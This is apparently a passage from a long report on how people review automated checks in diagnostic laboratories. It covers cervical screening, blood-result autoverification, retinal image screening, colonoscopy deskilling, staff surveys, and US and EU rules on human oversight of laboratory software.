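The last column, however, shows that the software's ranking of slides by disease risk hardly helped to identify inadequate ones. Outside the no-review group, inadequate slides were most common among those ranked as low-risk, presumably because a slide with few cells has little that could look abnormal. If the laboratory had archived the no-review group unread, about one woman in 42 in that group would have received a negative result from a sample that staff considered inadequate. A quick human check classed only 45 of these slides as inadequate, whereas the final count was 110.

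The machines had a separate check for unreadable slides, which rejected 3% to 4% of slides for reasons such as too few cells, clumped cells or a faulty barcode. The 110 inadequate slides had passed this check. A program that estimates tumour cell percentage could make the same kind of mistake, which is another reason to set a minimum cell count as well.

A mistake in cervical screening is also easier to correct. In England at the time of the trial, women were tested every three to five years, and precancer usually develops slowly enough for the next test to find it. If a sample was inadequate, the woman had to return to have cells taken again. A patient with advanced lung cancer may have only one chance at sequencing before treatment starts.

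### Rescreening and workload limits

US regulations require laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the cervical slides that each screener calls negative. This is an early example of an audit sample required by law. The sample is only partly random because it must include some slides from women at higher risk as well as some chosen at random. A separate rule limits each screener to 100 slides a day.

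In England, staff instead did a rapid review, lasting about 90 seconds, of every slide that the first screener had called negative or inadequate. MAVARIC gives a rough measure of the effect. In its manual readings, the first screener called about 42,800 slides negative. Rapid review and the checks that followed changed 161 of these to low-grade abnormalities and 15 to high-grade ones.

If staff had instead rescreened a random 10% of slides and been equally good at finding errors, they would have found about 16 low-grade abnormalities and one or two high-grade ones. Rapid review of every slide found ten times as many but took about three times as long, since a full reading took more than five minutes. A full rescreen is presumably more thorough, but it would have to find more than three times as many errors per slide to be the better use of staff time. This calculation leaves out the higher-risk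 slides in the American sample, where each rescreen should find more errors.

Serious errors remained even after rapid review of every negative slide. After the first reading and the rapid review, 45 of the 707 women with CIN2+ still had a negative result from manual reading, and 97 had a negative result with the machines.

English guidelines also limited screeners to five hours at the microscope a day, with a break at least every two hours. In MAVARIC's workload survey, staff read eight or nine slides an hour by hand and 19 or 20 with a machine. At those rates, a screener could read about 45 slides by hand in a five-hour day, or nearly 100 with a machine. Software can thus double the number of decisions a person makes under a limit on hours, but not under a limit on slides. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* notes this problem and calls for new workload limits for automated systems.

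MAVARIC didn't compare different limits, so it can't show how many errors either kind of limit prevents. A pathology laboratory faces the same choice for staff who confirm automated passes. It could randomly vary how many passes each person confirms per day and measure how often they catch inserted faults.

### Digital cytology since MAVARIC

Newer systems use AI to classify cells on scanned slides. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* describes a Chinese cohort of 0.7 million women in which cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the AI's normal results. AI-assisted reading was also more sensitive for CIN2+ than manual reading, the opposite of MAVARIC's finding.

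The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if 97% of all slides are normal, cytologists would confirm about 97% of "normal" labels assigned at random. If the cytologists knew what the AI had decided, they may also have deferred to it, which would raise the figure further. MAVARIC's count of precancers in the no-review group is a better guide to safety, because staff also read those slides by hand and biopsies settled most of the serious disagreements.

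*Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer* reports a randomised trial comparing AI alone, cytopathologists alone and cytopathologists with AI. Their areas under the curve for detecting any abnormality were 0.944, 0.959 and 0.995, respectively. Cytopathologists with AI had better specificity than AI alone but similar sensitivity. They evidently removed false alarms without finding many more abnormal slides, as one would expect if reviewers correct the AI's wrong flags more easily than its misses.

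These systems save a lot of time. In *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*, one pathologist took an average of 137 seconds per slide with a microscope and 44 seconds with AI, and reported similar numbers of high-grade abnormalities (48 and 53 in 485 cases). The British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI-assisted digital cytology* reports a model in which AI cuts the staff time for reading and reporting slides in England by almost 70%, while people still make every final decision. The model does not measure whether people would still notice what the AI missed. In MAVARIC, a similar gain in reading speed came with a loss of sensitivity.

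The slides that laboratories read have also changed. English laboratories now test samples for human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancers, and read only the slides of women who test positive. A no-review group drawn from those slides would probably contain more disease than the one in MAVARIC, so that trial's reassuring result may no longer apply.

### Blood results released without a person

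Laboratories that measure substances in blood, such as sodium or thyroid hormones, use autoverification. Software checks each result against a set of rules, releases the results that pass them all, and holds the rest for a person to review. It typically checks whether the result is within set limits, whether it differs too much from the patient's last one (a delta check), and whether something in the sample, such as burst red cells, could have distorted it.

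In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, software released 71.1% of test results but cleared every test on only 21% of tubes. The tube figure is lower because staff have to look at a tube if any of its results fails. If each test independently had a 71% chance of passing, every test would pass on about 26% of tubes with four tests and 18% of tubes with five.

When a specimen has to pass several checks, fewer specimens need review if failures tend to occur together. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a system that passed between 83% and 91% of results for each of five thyroid tests. If every specimen had all five tests and the failures were independent, about 56% of specimens would have passed, but 75.2% of the 57,488 specimens did. A laboratory that checks slides for blur, folds, missing tissue, staining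 and tumour content should expect a similar pattern. Even if each check passes 95% of slides, as few as 77% may pass all five, and the rest would need review.

Release rates don't measure how many wrong results were released. During a trial run at the thyroid laboratory, two senior technologists checked for wrong results in a random sample of 151 of the 4,540 specimens that had passed. They found none, but a sample of that size is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, more than 800 of the 43,000 specimens that later passed in routine use would have been wrong. The true number is probably much lower, but the audit was too small to confirm this.

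The main weakness of such rules is that they can miss errors that leave a result looking normal. If a nurse mixed up two patients' tubes and both sodium results were within the limits, the software would release both. A delta check could catch the mistake only if one of the patients had an earlier result that was clearly different.

The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* advise laboratories to check that every rule works as written before the software can release any results to patients. A neural network that judges biopsies is harder to test because it has no list of rules to check one by one. Blood analysers also have advantages that adequacy software lacks. Staff regularly run control samples with known values, many patients have earlier results for comparison, and a doubtful sample can usually be rerun. A biopsy has no earlier tumour percentage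 to compare with, and repeating the DNA measurement uses more tissue.

### Software that sorts blood cells for a person to confirm

Laboratories can use a system such as CellaVision to help count each type of white cell in a patient's blood. It photographs individual cells on a smear and suggests a type for each. A laboratory scientist then looks through the sorted pictures, moves any that are in the wrong group and approves the count. The scientist therefore reviews every case after the software has run, with its answer already on the screen.

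Reviewers change the software's label more often for some types of white cell than for others. *A critical analysis of CellaVision systems in the modern hematology laboratory* (Panozzo, Ramnarain and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which the software's suggestion matched the reviewer's final label for about 96% of neutrophils and lymphocytes, the two most common types. The match was 89% for monocytes, 66% for eosinophils and 62% for basophils, the rarest type.

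Those figures may overstate the software's accuracy, because reviewers who defer to a wrong label will count it as correct. The reviewers' changes may also have been wrong, because people find the rare cells difficult too. In another study, 73 technologists counted cells by microscope, and their counts agreed well with an expert reference for neutrophils (*r*² = 0.87) but poorly for basophils (0.32).

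The evidence is better for blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. In a study of patients with known blood cancers, the software's blast counts agreed only moderately with microscope counts (*r*² = 0.57). After reviewers corrected the software's labels, *r*² rose to 0.9. The software often mistook one kind of blast for a lymphocyte, and reviewers caught many of these errors. This comparison is more convincing than an override rate because the microscope counts did not depend on the software's labels.

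Reviewers seem to contribute much less to neutrophil counts. Researchers in Denmark compared counts before and after review in 4,354 samples and found a median difference of only 0.044 × 10⁹ cells per litre. Measured against the reviewed counts, the unreviewed counts detected low neutrophils with 97.7% sensitivity and 99.1% specificity. Panozzo and colleagues suggest that laboratories could release the unreviewed count as a preliminary result. Doctors would get the count sooner, and a scientist would still look for blasts before the final report.

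Adequacy checks might be divided in a similar way, with software counting the cells and a pathologist looking for types of tissue on which the software is known to fail. Mistakes in a neutrophil count can partly cancel out, though, if the software mistakes some neutrophils for other cells and some other cells for neutrophils. A program that consistently mistakes inflamed cells for tumour will overestimate the tumour percentage however many cells it counts. A scientist can also look at each of the hundred or so white cells in a typical blood count, whereas nobody can check every nucleus in a biopsy.

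Reviewers of sorted cells face the same limit as cervical screeners, since they can't correct a cell the system never photographed. According to *Molecular Pathology, Artificial Intelligence, and New Technologies in Hematologic Diagnostics*, Scopio's newer scanners capture the entire smear, including its thin outer edge, so a reviewer can look beyond the software's selection. Analysers can also flag the samples that need most attention. *Possibilities and limitations of digital microscopy of blood smear* found one company's labels satisfactory for the main white cell groups but recommended extra checks, possibly under a microscope, for samples flagged for blasts or other immature cells.

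### Rejected eye images in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, so clinics photograph patients' eyes to find those who need treatment. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how nurses in eleven Thai clinics used Google's software for this screening. The researchers visited the clinics regularly over eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Before the software arrived, a nurse assessed each image and then sent it to an ophthalmologist. Nurses varied in how well they could assess the images.

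The software gave a result within minutes, but it first checked whether each image was good enough to grade, and it rejected about a fifth of them. Poor lighting was one cause, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. Nurses spent time retaking photographs, and some were frustrated when the software rejected an image they thought they could read. If a patient still had no gradable image, the clinic had to refer them to a specialist. For some patients this meant a second journey and more time off work, even if their eyes were healthy.

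The share of images rejected differs from the share of patients affected. If a nurse takes one photograph of each eye and the software rejects 21% of photographs, about 38% of patients will have at least one rejected, assuming rejections are independent. The real share is probably lower, because a dark room or a cloudy lens tends to spoil both photographs.

The clinics ran the check at the best time, while the patient was still there and the nurse could take another photograph. But the nurse could not release an image that the software had wrongly rejected. Having a specialist read the rejected images remotely might have spared some patients the journey. Letting nurses release the images would have been riskier, since an image that looks acceptable to a nurse can still obscure early disease.

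*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), an earlier accuracy study, could not have revealed the problem because it tested the algorithm on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme that had all already been judged gradable. The prostate software was likewise tested only on good slides. A laboratory can avoid this surprise by running new software on a week of its own unselected slides and counting the rejections before anyone acts on them.

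Later evidence is more favourable on accuracy but leaves the question of rejected images open. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on a prospective study in working clinics, accepts that the data support the software's robustness. But it lists the practical advantages claimed for such systems as unanswered questions. These include whether patients are more likely to attend a referral if they hear the result at once, and whether the software decides more objectively which images are ungradable. Objectivity is useful only if the cut-off suits the clinic, because a program that consistently rejects readable images still sends people on needless journeys.

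The Thai experience applies more directly to image quality in pathology than to specimen adequacy, because a technician can rescan a blurred slide much as a nurse can retake a photograph.

### Whether reviewers keep their skill

All these arrangements rely on people's ability to recognise mistakes, which may fade if software does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the live video.

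*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which looked only at colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is equivalent to finding adenomas in about one fewer patient in every 17.

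Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so the fall could have other causes. For example, patients may have differed between the two periods, especially if doctors used AI for those they thought most likely to have adenomas. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* urges caution for similar reasons but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

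| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. But the trial could have missed a moderate decline in performance. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

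The two studies also tested different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients but not others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI, since it didn't improve their results, and so their skills were less likely to decline.

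The Polish situation is closer to a pathology laboratory's, because pathologists would confirm the software's tumour percentage on most biopsies but have to estimate it themselves when the software is out of service or refers an unusual specimen. But searching a moving video is a different skill from judging a still image, and neither colonoscopy study tested whether doctors became worse at spotting the AI's mistakes.

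To check whether pathologists are losing skill, a laboratory could hide the software's output on a small random share of biopsies each month and have them estimate the tumour percentage themselves. It could then compare their estimates with the tumour content later inferred from sequencing. If the average error grew over a year while the mix of specimens stayed the same, the pathologists would probably be losing the skill their reviews depend on.

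## What laboratory staff say about reviewing automated assessments

Tests like these show how accurate reviewers are, but not why they accept one output and override another. Surveys, interviews and observation can reveal those reasons, along with workarounds that error rates don't show. They can't establish how often reviewers are wrong, because reviewers can't report mistakes they didn't notice.

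### How much of the work staff would hand over

*Physician perspectives on integration of artificial intelligence into diagnostic pathology* (Sarwar, Dent and colleagues, 2019) reports an online survey of 487 pathologists and trainees, nearly all in North America and Europe. About 48% wanted diagnostic decisions to remain mainly human, 25% wanted people and AI to share them equally, and 20% wanted AI to take the dominant role. Most were presumably imagining software they had never used. The survey was also voluntary and anonymous, so people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

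The same respondents were more welcoming of AI in quality assurance, where 69% expected it to provide an additional level of checking. An additional level leaves the human check in place, so a respondent could expect this and still object to software that releases scans by itself.

The survey *Awareness and Attitude Toward Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students and Pathology Trainees*, published in 2025, had 394 respondents and distinguished three tasks that AI might do.

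| Task | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose further stains | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Detect abnormalities on a slide | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| Make a diagnosis from a slide | 56% | 28% | 15% |

Respondents were more willing to let AI do supporting tasks than make diagnoses, which suggests they might accept automated quality checks too. However, the researchers asked what AI could be used for, not whether a person should check the result. Their list of possible uses also left out image quality and tumour content, and medical students were keener on automated diagnosis than the pathology trainees.

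Few surveys seem to ask about specific checks. *Computational pathology in 2030* searched the literature up to August 2022 and found nine relevant surveys, which mostly asked for general opinions. *Pathologists' user experience in the era of digital pathology* (Sughayer, Souan and Tadros, 2025) later surveyed 40 pathologists in Jordan, some of whom had no slide scanner and so had little basis for their answers. A laboratory would learn more by asking its own staff whether they would let a program release a scan that nobody had opened, and then asking the same about a biopsy.

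Researchers seldom ask the technicians and laboratory scientists who do much of this checking. In one exception, *Artificial Intelligence in Digital Pathology*, Giovagnoli, Ciucciarelli and colleagues (2021) surveyed 149 biomedical laboratory technicians, who rated their own knowledge of AI as low. By contrast, all 16 people interviewed for *Pathologists' first opinions on barriers and facilitators of computational pathology adoption* were pathologists or trainees. Pathologists can describe the bad images that reach them, but they don't see the ones a technician has already caught, or know why the technician let others through.

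### What reviewers want to see

The *xPath* study of tumour grading (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2020), mentioned earlier for its three wrong grades, also recorded what its 12 participants said and did. The system let a pathologist trace a suggested grade back to the tissue. Clicking on a criterion, such as the number of dividing cells, opened a set of image samples, each with a probability, a confidence level and a heat map. Another click showed the sample's place on the slide. The pathologist could then approve the finding, decline it or mark it as uncertain.

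Some participants used the heat maps to work out why the program was wrong. One suspected that it had mistaken neutrophils for dividing cells. Others found the maps confusing, particularly when the highlights were scattered across the image. Most ignored the program when checking whether the tumour had invaded the brain, because they thought it was quicker to look for themselves.

Participants also preferred false alarms to missed features because they could decline a false alarm. That preference may weaken in daily use, since the Oxford scientists soon learned to ignore many of PathProfiler's repeat flags.

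*Holding AI to Account* (2022) draws on fieldwork from a trial of software that placed prompts on mammograms. Readers had to interpret each prompt using their training and their knowledge of what colleagues would count as suspicious, because a prompt alone didn't establish that there was a lesion. The original researchers called this "repair". A technician who sees a blur flag has a similar job, because the flag doesn't identify the cause of the blur.

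### Extra clicks and delays

Participants took an average of 7 minutes 13 seconds per case with xPath, 1 minute 17 seconds longer than with an ordinary viewer. They followed their usual routine and then also reviewed the program's evidence. Adding that much time to each of 10,000 specimens a year would take about 214 more hours of staff time.

Yet participants felt that xPath took less effort, and all 12 preferred it. (The published average effort score of 0.91 must contain an error, because the scale starts at 1.) Searching for dividing cells at high magnification is tiring, so a tool that finds them may feel easier to use even if the whole job takes longer. A laboratory therefore has to time the work to find out whether software makes it faster.

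Extra steps don't always slow people down. Many of the same researchers later built a system that guides pathologists to likely dividing cells, described in *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). With it, 15 participants saw more than twice as many of these cells per minute as when they searched by hand, and identified them more accurately. Their impressions matched these measurements, as they also reported less mental effort and more confidence.

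Delays in routine work are harder to interpret. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* (Deman, Broeckx and colleagues, 2025) describes an Antwerp laboratory that introduced software for prostate biopsies in 2024. In the first three months, pathologists took about 7 hours longer to report a case than in the same months of 2023. Over the rest of the year, they took about 9 hours less. The researchers attribute the early delay to learning. But reporting times had already varied by more than 10 hours within 2023, partly because more prostate specialists were on site early that year. The later improvement may also be partly due to staffing.

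The number of antibody stains per case was about a quarter lower from the first three months onward, so pathologists seem to have relied on the software to avoid extra stains while they were still getting used to it. Using fewer stains saves tissue, but the study didn't check whether any of the omitted stains would have changed a diagnosis.

Recording an independent judgement can also be too much work. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes Articulate Pro, a study of Paige's prostate software at three English hospitals. In one phase, pathologists had to enter their full diagnosis before opening the software's output, then use another stain or a second opinion to resolve certain disagreements. The researchers cut this phase short at one hospital after only 11 cases because the data entry and follow-up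 took too long.

At the other two hospitals, pathologists followed up 158 of 386 cases and changed the report in 21, but only five of those changes might have affected treatment. In the veterinary experiment, answering first added no measurable time, so the form and the compulsory follow-up were probably the main burden. A pathologist who enters a single tumour cell percentage before seeing the software's figure would have much less to do.

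How a laboratory connects its systems may also matter. Kalra and Johnston (2026), in *Assessing Digital Readiness in Diagnostic and Clinical Pathology*, argue that switching between platforms makes work less efficient, though they offer a framework rather than measurements. In Articulate Pro, only the hospital that had fully integrated the software with its laboratory system had a statistically significant time saving. That hospital also handled the most study cases, so integration may not have been the reason.

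### Who feels responsible for a wrong pass

Sarwar and colleagues asked who should be liable when a person and AI together make a diagnostic error. Half of respondents thought the person should remain mainly responsible, 44% thought the pathologist and the vendor should be equally liable, and 6% thought the vendor should be mainly liable.

Patients also seem to want a pathologist to be responsible. In a UK survey published in 2025, *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, 122 of 130 patients agreed that they would be comfortable with AI-assisted reading of their prostate biopsy but would want to know that a pathologist was responsible. The statement combines two opinions, so we can't tell from the figure how many would be comfortable without that assurance.

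These answers concern diagnosis, where one person signs the report. It is less clear who is responsible when a quality check wrongly passes a scan. If a program accepts a scan with a missing core and a technician confirms it, the pathologist who signs the report may have no reason to suspect a problem. The technician may expect the pathologist to notice the missing core, while the pathologist assumes that someone has already checked the scan.

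*Holding AI to Account* discusses older research on how people in organisations justify their actions by appealing to rules and purposes that their colleagues recognise. A technician who confirms an automated pass can say they followed the laboratory's procedure, while one who overrides it has to defend a personal judgement. This could lead staff to defer to the automated assessment even when they feel fully responsible for the result.

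The Antwerp laboratory gives its pathologists final authority, and Deman and colleagues argue that the pathologists assess every slide both with and without the software's markings. But the software also fills in part of the report, and a pathologist who has seen its markings can't then give an unaided opinion. Pathologists can use their final authority to correct an error only if they notice it.

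### What pathologists said and what they did

Articulate Pro is one of the few studies that allows pathologists' opinions to be compared with measurements from the same hospitals. Eight of the 11 pathologists completed the survey at the end of the study.

| Pathologists' answers | Measured result |
|---|---|
| One of eight thought the software might reduce requests for antibody stains | The share of cases with a request fell from 26–40% to 14–24% across the three hospitals |
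| Six saw potential to save time | Time to report fell significantly at one hospital of three |
| All eight were confident that most cases without a flag would prove benign | 17 of 174 cases without a flag were cancer or suspicious |
| Three worried that the software's cancer grade might influence theirs, and three did not | The overall mix of grades did not change detectably |

The first row shows the clearest mismatch. Pathologists ordered far fewer stains with the software, but hardly any expected this. They may have attributed their decisions to the individual cases and not noticed the trend. People who can't see how software has changed their ordering are unlikely to notice a gradual decline in how carefully they check what it passes.

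The entries in the third row are consistent, because about 90% of the unflagged cases were benign, which counts as "most". Of the 17 exceptions, two were cancers and 15 were small areas that looked suspicious but were not conclusive, a category the software was not trained to identify separately. Still, an answer of "most" gives little information about safety. The pathologists ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the software's most useful function, and this is also where a missed cancer would do the most harm.

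The exceptions also became much rarer when pathologists could open the output at any time. At the two hospitals that completed both phases, 11 of 54 unflagged cases (20%) were cancer or suspicious when pathologists had to diagnose first, compared with 2 of 90 (2%) when they did not. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference, which we would expect if pathologists had begun to defer to the software's all-clear.

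Browning and colleagues suggest another explanation, that pathologists may have overthought doubtful cases in the earlier phase because they knew the software would check them afterwards. The mix of patients may also have differed. An independent reading of the 90 later cases would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers did not have one.

Even the diagnoses that pathologists entered before seeing the software's output were not fully independent of it. In one case, a pathologist noticed a tiny area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain. Knowing that the software's output would come next, the pathologist entered a benign diagnosis and waited. The software flagged the area, a stain was done, and the final diagnosis was cancer. The study counts this as a diagnosis changed after AI assistance, although the pathologist had already seen the area and might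 have ordered the stain anyway. Reviewers may still leave difficult decisions to the software even if a laboratory hides the output until they answer.

The last row is weak reassurance about grading, because the overall mix of grades could stay the same even if the software led pathologists to raise some grades and lower others.

In the xPath sessions, participants rated their confidence in their own diagnoses at 6 out of 7 on average, but some knew they had not looked at everything. One admitted to concentrating on the marked boxes: "I would forget that I should look at the entire case myself." Another said they would have checked the remaining areas if they had had more time. So reviewers can know they ought to search the whole slide and still not do it. Similarly, pathologists in the tumour cell experiment gave some weight even to poor estimates.

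### Errors that both the software and the reviewer miss

The three wrong grades in the xPath sessions got past both the software and a person. They were discovered because a neuropathologist had already graded the cases. In routine work, nobody has the right answer in advance, so a similar error is reported as an incident only if someone later discovers it and traces it to the original check.

Articulate Pro's accuracy figures could not have shown such errors, because the study compared the software's output with the final report, which the pathologist signed after seeing that output.

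Image faults can also go unrecorded because a technician who rescans a slide has solved the immediate problem and has little reason to report it. The Articulate Pro study excluded 14 of 1,660 cases because of problems with the AI platform, but it acknowledges that it did not systematically record technical failures, such as slides that failed to scan properly.

*Holding AI to Account* recounts a study of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s that helps to explain such gaps. The clinic's files lacked information that researchers wanted, but staff could use them because they already knew the patients, their colleagues and the clinic's routines. Similarly, a laboratory entry that reads "rescanned" is enough for a colleague, but someone counting false passes can't tell from it whether the software had accepted the first image or who noticed the fault.

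## What laws, device clearances and professional guidance require of the reviewer

Laws and guidance often require a person to check a specimen or approve what software recommends, but they seldom require anyone to measure how well that person does it. They show where review is required, but tests are needed to find out whether it works.

### US laboratory rules

US clinical laboratories must follow federal rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). eCFR's *§ 493.1242 Standard*, part of the government's online copy of its regulations, requires each laboratory to write and follow a policy on which specimens it accepts and rejects. eCFR's *Analytic Systems* requires the procedure manual to cover how staff detect badly prepared slides, and the laboratory director to approve and sign each procedure. These sections don't set a minimum tumour cell percentage or specify which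 member of staff must check it.

eCFR's *§ 493.1283 Standard* requires staff to record the condition of any specimen that fails the laboratory's criteria and what happened to it. An older copy of the rules, CDC's *Addendum S*, requires the same information on the test report. An inspector could use these records to count rejected specimens but not to identify false passes, because staff don't have to record why they accepted a specimen.

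A qualified person must sign each tissue report. If the signature is electronic, the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis must authorise it, according to FindLaw's *§ 42.493.1273 Standard*. Software therefore can't sign out a diagnosis by itself, but the signature doesn't prove that the pathologist separately checked a tumour percentage calculated by software.

The CLIA rules closest to a test of reviewers are those on control materials, which have known results. Laboratories must monitor accuracy over time, including variation between operators. Staff must take turns testing the controls and handle them like patients' specimens. If a laboratory applied these rules to quality checks, every reviewer would regularly receive slides with known faults mixed into their ordinary work.

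It isn't clear that a laboratory has to do this, because the rule applies to a "test system", meaning the instructions, equipment and supplies needed to produce a test result. CDC's *CLIAC Reg Assmt WG Final Report 2024* records an advisory workgroup's view that the definition should include any software algorithm used to generate a result. Even with that change, a blur check might fall outside the definition because it produces no patient result. A program whose tumour percentage appears in the patient's report would be more likely to count.

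CLIA requires laboratories to rescreen 10% of negative cervical screening slides, but this rule doesn't cover biopsies.

### What Leica's image check may do alone

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices through its 510(k) process, in which it decides whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. On 7 August 2026, the FDA cleared Aperio iQC DX, a program from the scanner manufacturer Leica Biosystems (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). The program looks for blur, stripes, air bubbles, pen marks and missing or clipped tissue, but it doesn't judge whether a biopsy contains enough tumour.

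The table draws on FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the program, FDA's separate summary for Leica's scanners, and the edition of Leica Biosystems' *Aperio iQC DX Software User's Guide* (2025) for markets outside the US.

| Step | What the machine does alone | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | The scanner checks image quality and reports problems | A technician prepares and loads the slides |
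| Looking for artefacts | The program analyses a copy of each image and reports "artifact detected" or "no artifact detected" for each type | Nothing |
| Judging the image | Nothing | A technician accepts or rejects it |
| Rescanning | Nothing; the program can't control the scanner | A technician corrects the slide if necessary, rescans it and checks the new image by eye |
| Deciding whether the image is fit for diagnosis | Nothing | The pathologist decides |

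Leica's program can't trigger a rescan, and it doesn't check the new image after one. By contrast, AIRAQc, the program at the cancer centre, uses preset thresholds to decide which images need a rescan.

FDA and Leica Biosystems describe the technician's job slightly differently. In its passage on quality control, FDA has staff review any image with artefacts, which could mean opening only flagged images. Leica tells users to review all of the program's output and continue their existing sampling checks. LabMedica's *AI Tool Identifies Slide Artifacts to Speed Digital Pathology Diagnosis* (2026), a trade report, states that users must review every image. In the worked example, staff would do 925 reviews if they opened only flagged images and 10,000 if they opened every image. A laboratory that opened only flagged images would have to rely on its sampling checks to find false passes.

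Even a rule that covers every image doesn't stop the technician from deferring to the program. The technician sees the program's result first, with coloured marks already on some of the artefacts, and can accept the image by pressing one key. The technician can't change that decision afterwards.

Careful review matters most for detecting missing tissue. Leica warns that the program may overlook very small fragments and faintly stained tissue. Dawson warned that scanners can also miss such tissue, so the program may fail on the same slides as the scanner it is checking. The technician can still catch the fault because the program displays an overview photograph with a box around the scanned area.

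FDA's accuracy figures are for the program alone. With one of the scanners, it detected 94.8% of images with missing or clipped tissue and wrongly flagged 7.3% of images without it. Half of the images in that test had the fault. If only 1% of a laboratory's scans had it, technicians would see about 95 correct flags and 725 wrong ones in every 10,000 scans, so only about 12% of flags would be right. The program would also pass five faulty scans, or about one in every 1,800 passes.

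Leica also gave FDA usability test results, but FDA's summary has no figure for how often technicians caught the program's mistakes. LabMedica mentions a study with Heidelberg University in which the program found artefacts that technicians had missed and cut hands-on review time by 69%. If technicians still opened every image, they must have spent much less time on each. LabMedica doesn't say whether they caught fewer of the program's misses as a result.

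Leica's marketing also gives a different impression from its user guide. Leica Biosystems' *Aperio iQC DX Software* includes the lines "Still Inspecting Slides by Eye? There's a Smarter Way," but the guide tells users not to rely solely on the program and to treat its output as supplementary.

Neither FDA's summary nor the guide's instructions on checking slides require a laboratory to calculate how often reviewers are right. The program also makes this harder than necessary, because by default it keeps images and results for up to seven days, and users can export a list of rejected slides only. When a technician overrules a flag, the slide is accepted, so the flag never appears in that list.

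A laboratory could still collect the figures each week, because the program lets users filter slides by the technician's decision and by whether the program found an artefact. For most accepted slides where the program found an artefact, the technician overruled its flag. For rejected slides where it found none, the technician caught a fault that the program missed. To estimate how many faults both missed, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of the accepted slides.

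### Tools that a laboratory builds itself

A US laboratory that introduces an unmodified FDA-cleared test system must show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy and precision. If the laboratory modifies the system or builds its own, it must establish the system's performance itself before reporting patients' results. The eCFR lists accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity among the properties to measure. A laboratory could apparently meet these requirements without testing the program and its reviewers together.

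FDA's role is less settled. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated laboratory-developed tests as medical devices. The case was about tests, so it leaves some doubt about whether FDA can regulate an in-house program that only checks images.

In *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that FDA's definition of a device excludes some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if the software doesn't analyse medical images and meets other conditions. A program that counts tumour cells on a slide therefore couldn't qualify for this exclusion. They add that a laboratory remains responsible for validating software and monitoring its quality even when FDA doesn't regulate it.

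### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

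Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A laboratory might try to meet the automation bias requirement with a training session, but in research mentioned earlier, clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

Device law mainly determines whether these duties apply to a quality check. AI in a medical or laboratory device is high-risk if that law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale. The EU's regulation on laboratory diagnostics sorts devices into classes A to D by risk. Manufacturers can declare most class A devices compliant themselves, but devices in the higher classes need an outside assessment.

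A program that only detects blur could fall into class A, in which case it would not be high-risk under this test. A program that decides whether a tumour sample is suitable for choosing a cancer drug would probably belong in a higher class. The class depends on the purpose the manufacturer claims, so different duties can apply to two programs that both analyse slides.

Hospitals can make devices for their own use under certain conditions without an outside assessment, so these devices seem to fall outside this route to high-risk status. A hospital could therefore face fewer oversight duties for a program it wrote than for an equivalent one it bought, even if its own program made more mistakes.

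These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the high-risk requirements until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as these, and until 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules could change again before then, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing medical and laboratory devices from most of the Act's direct requirements.

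### Professional guidance

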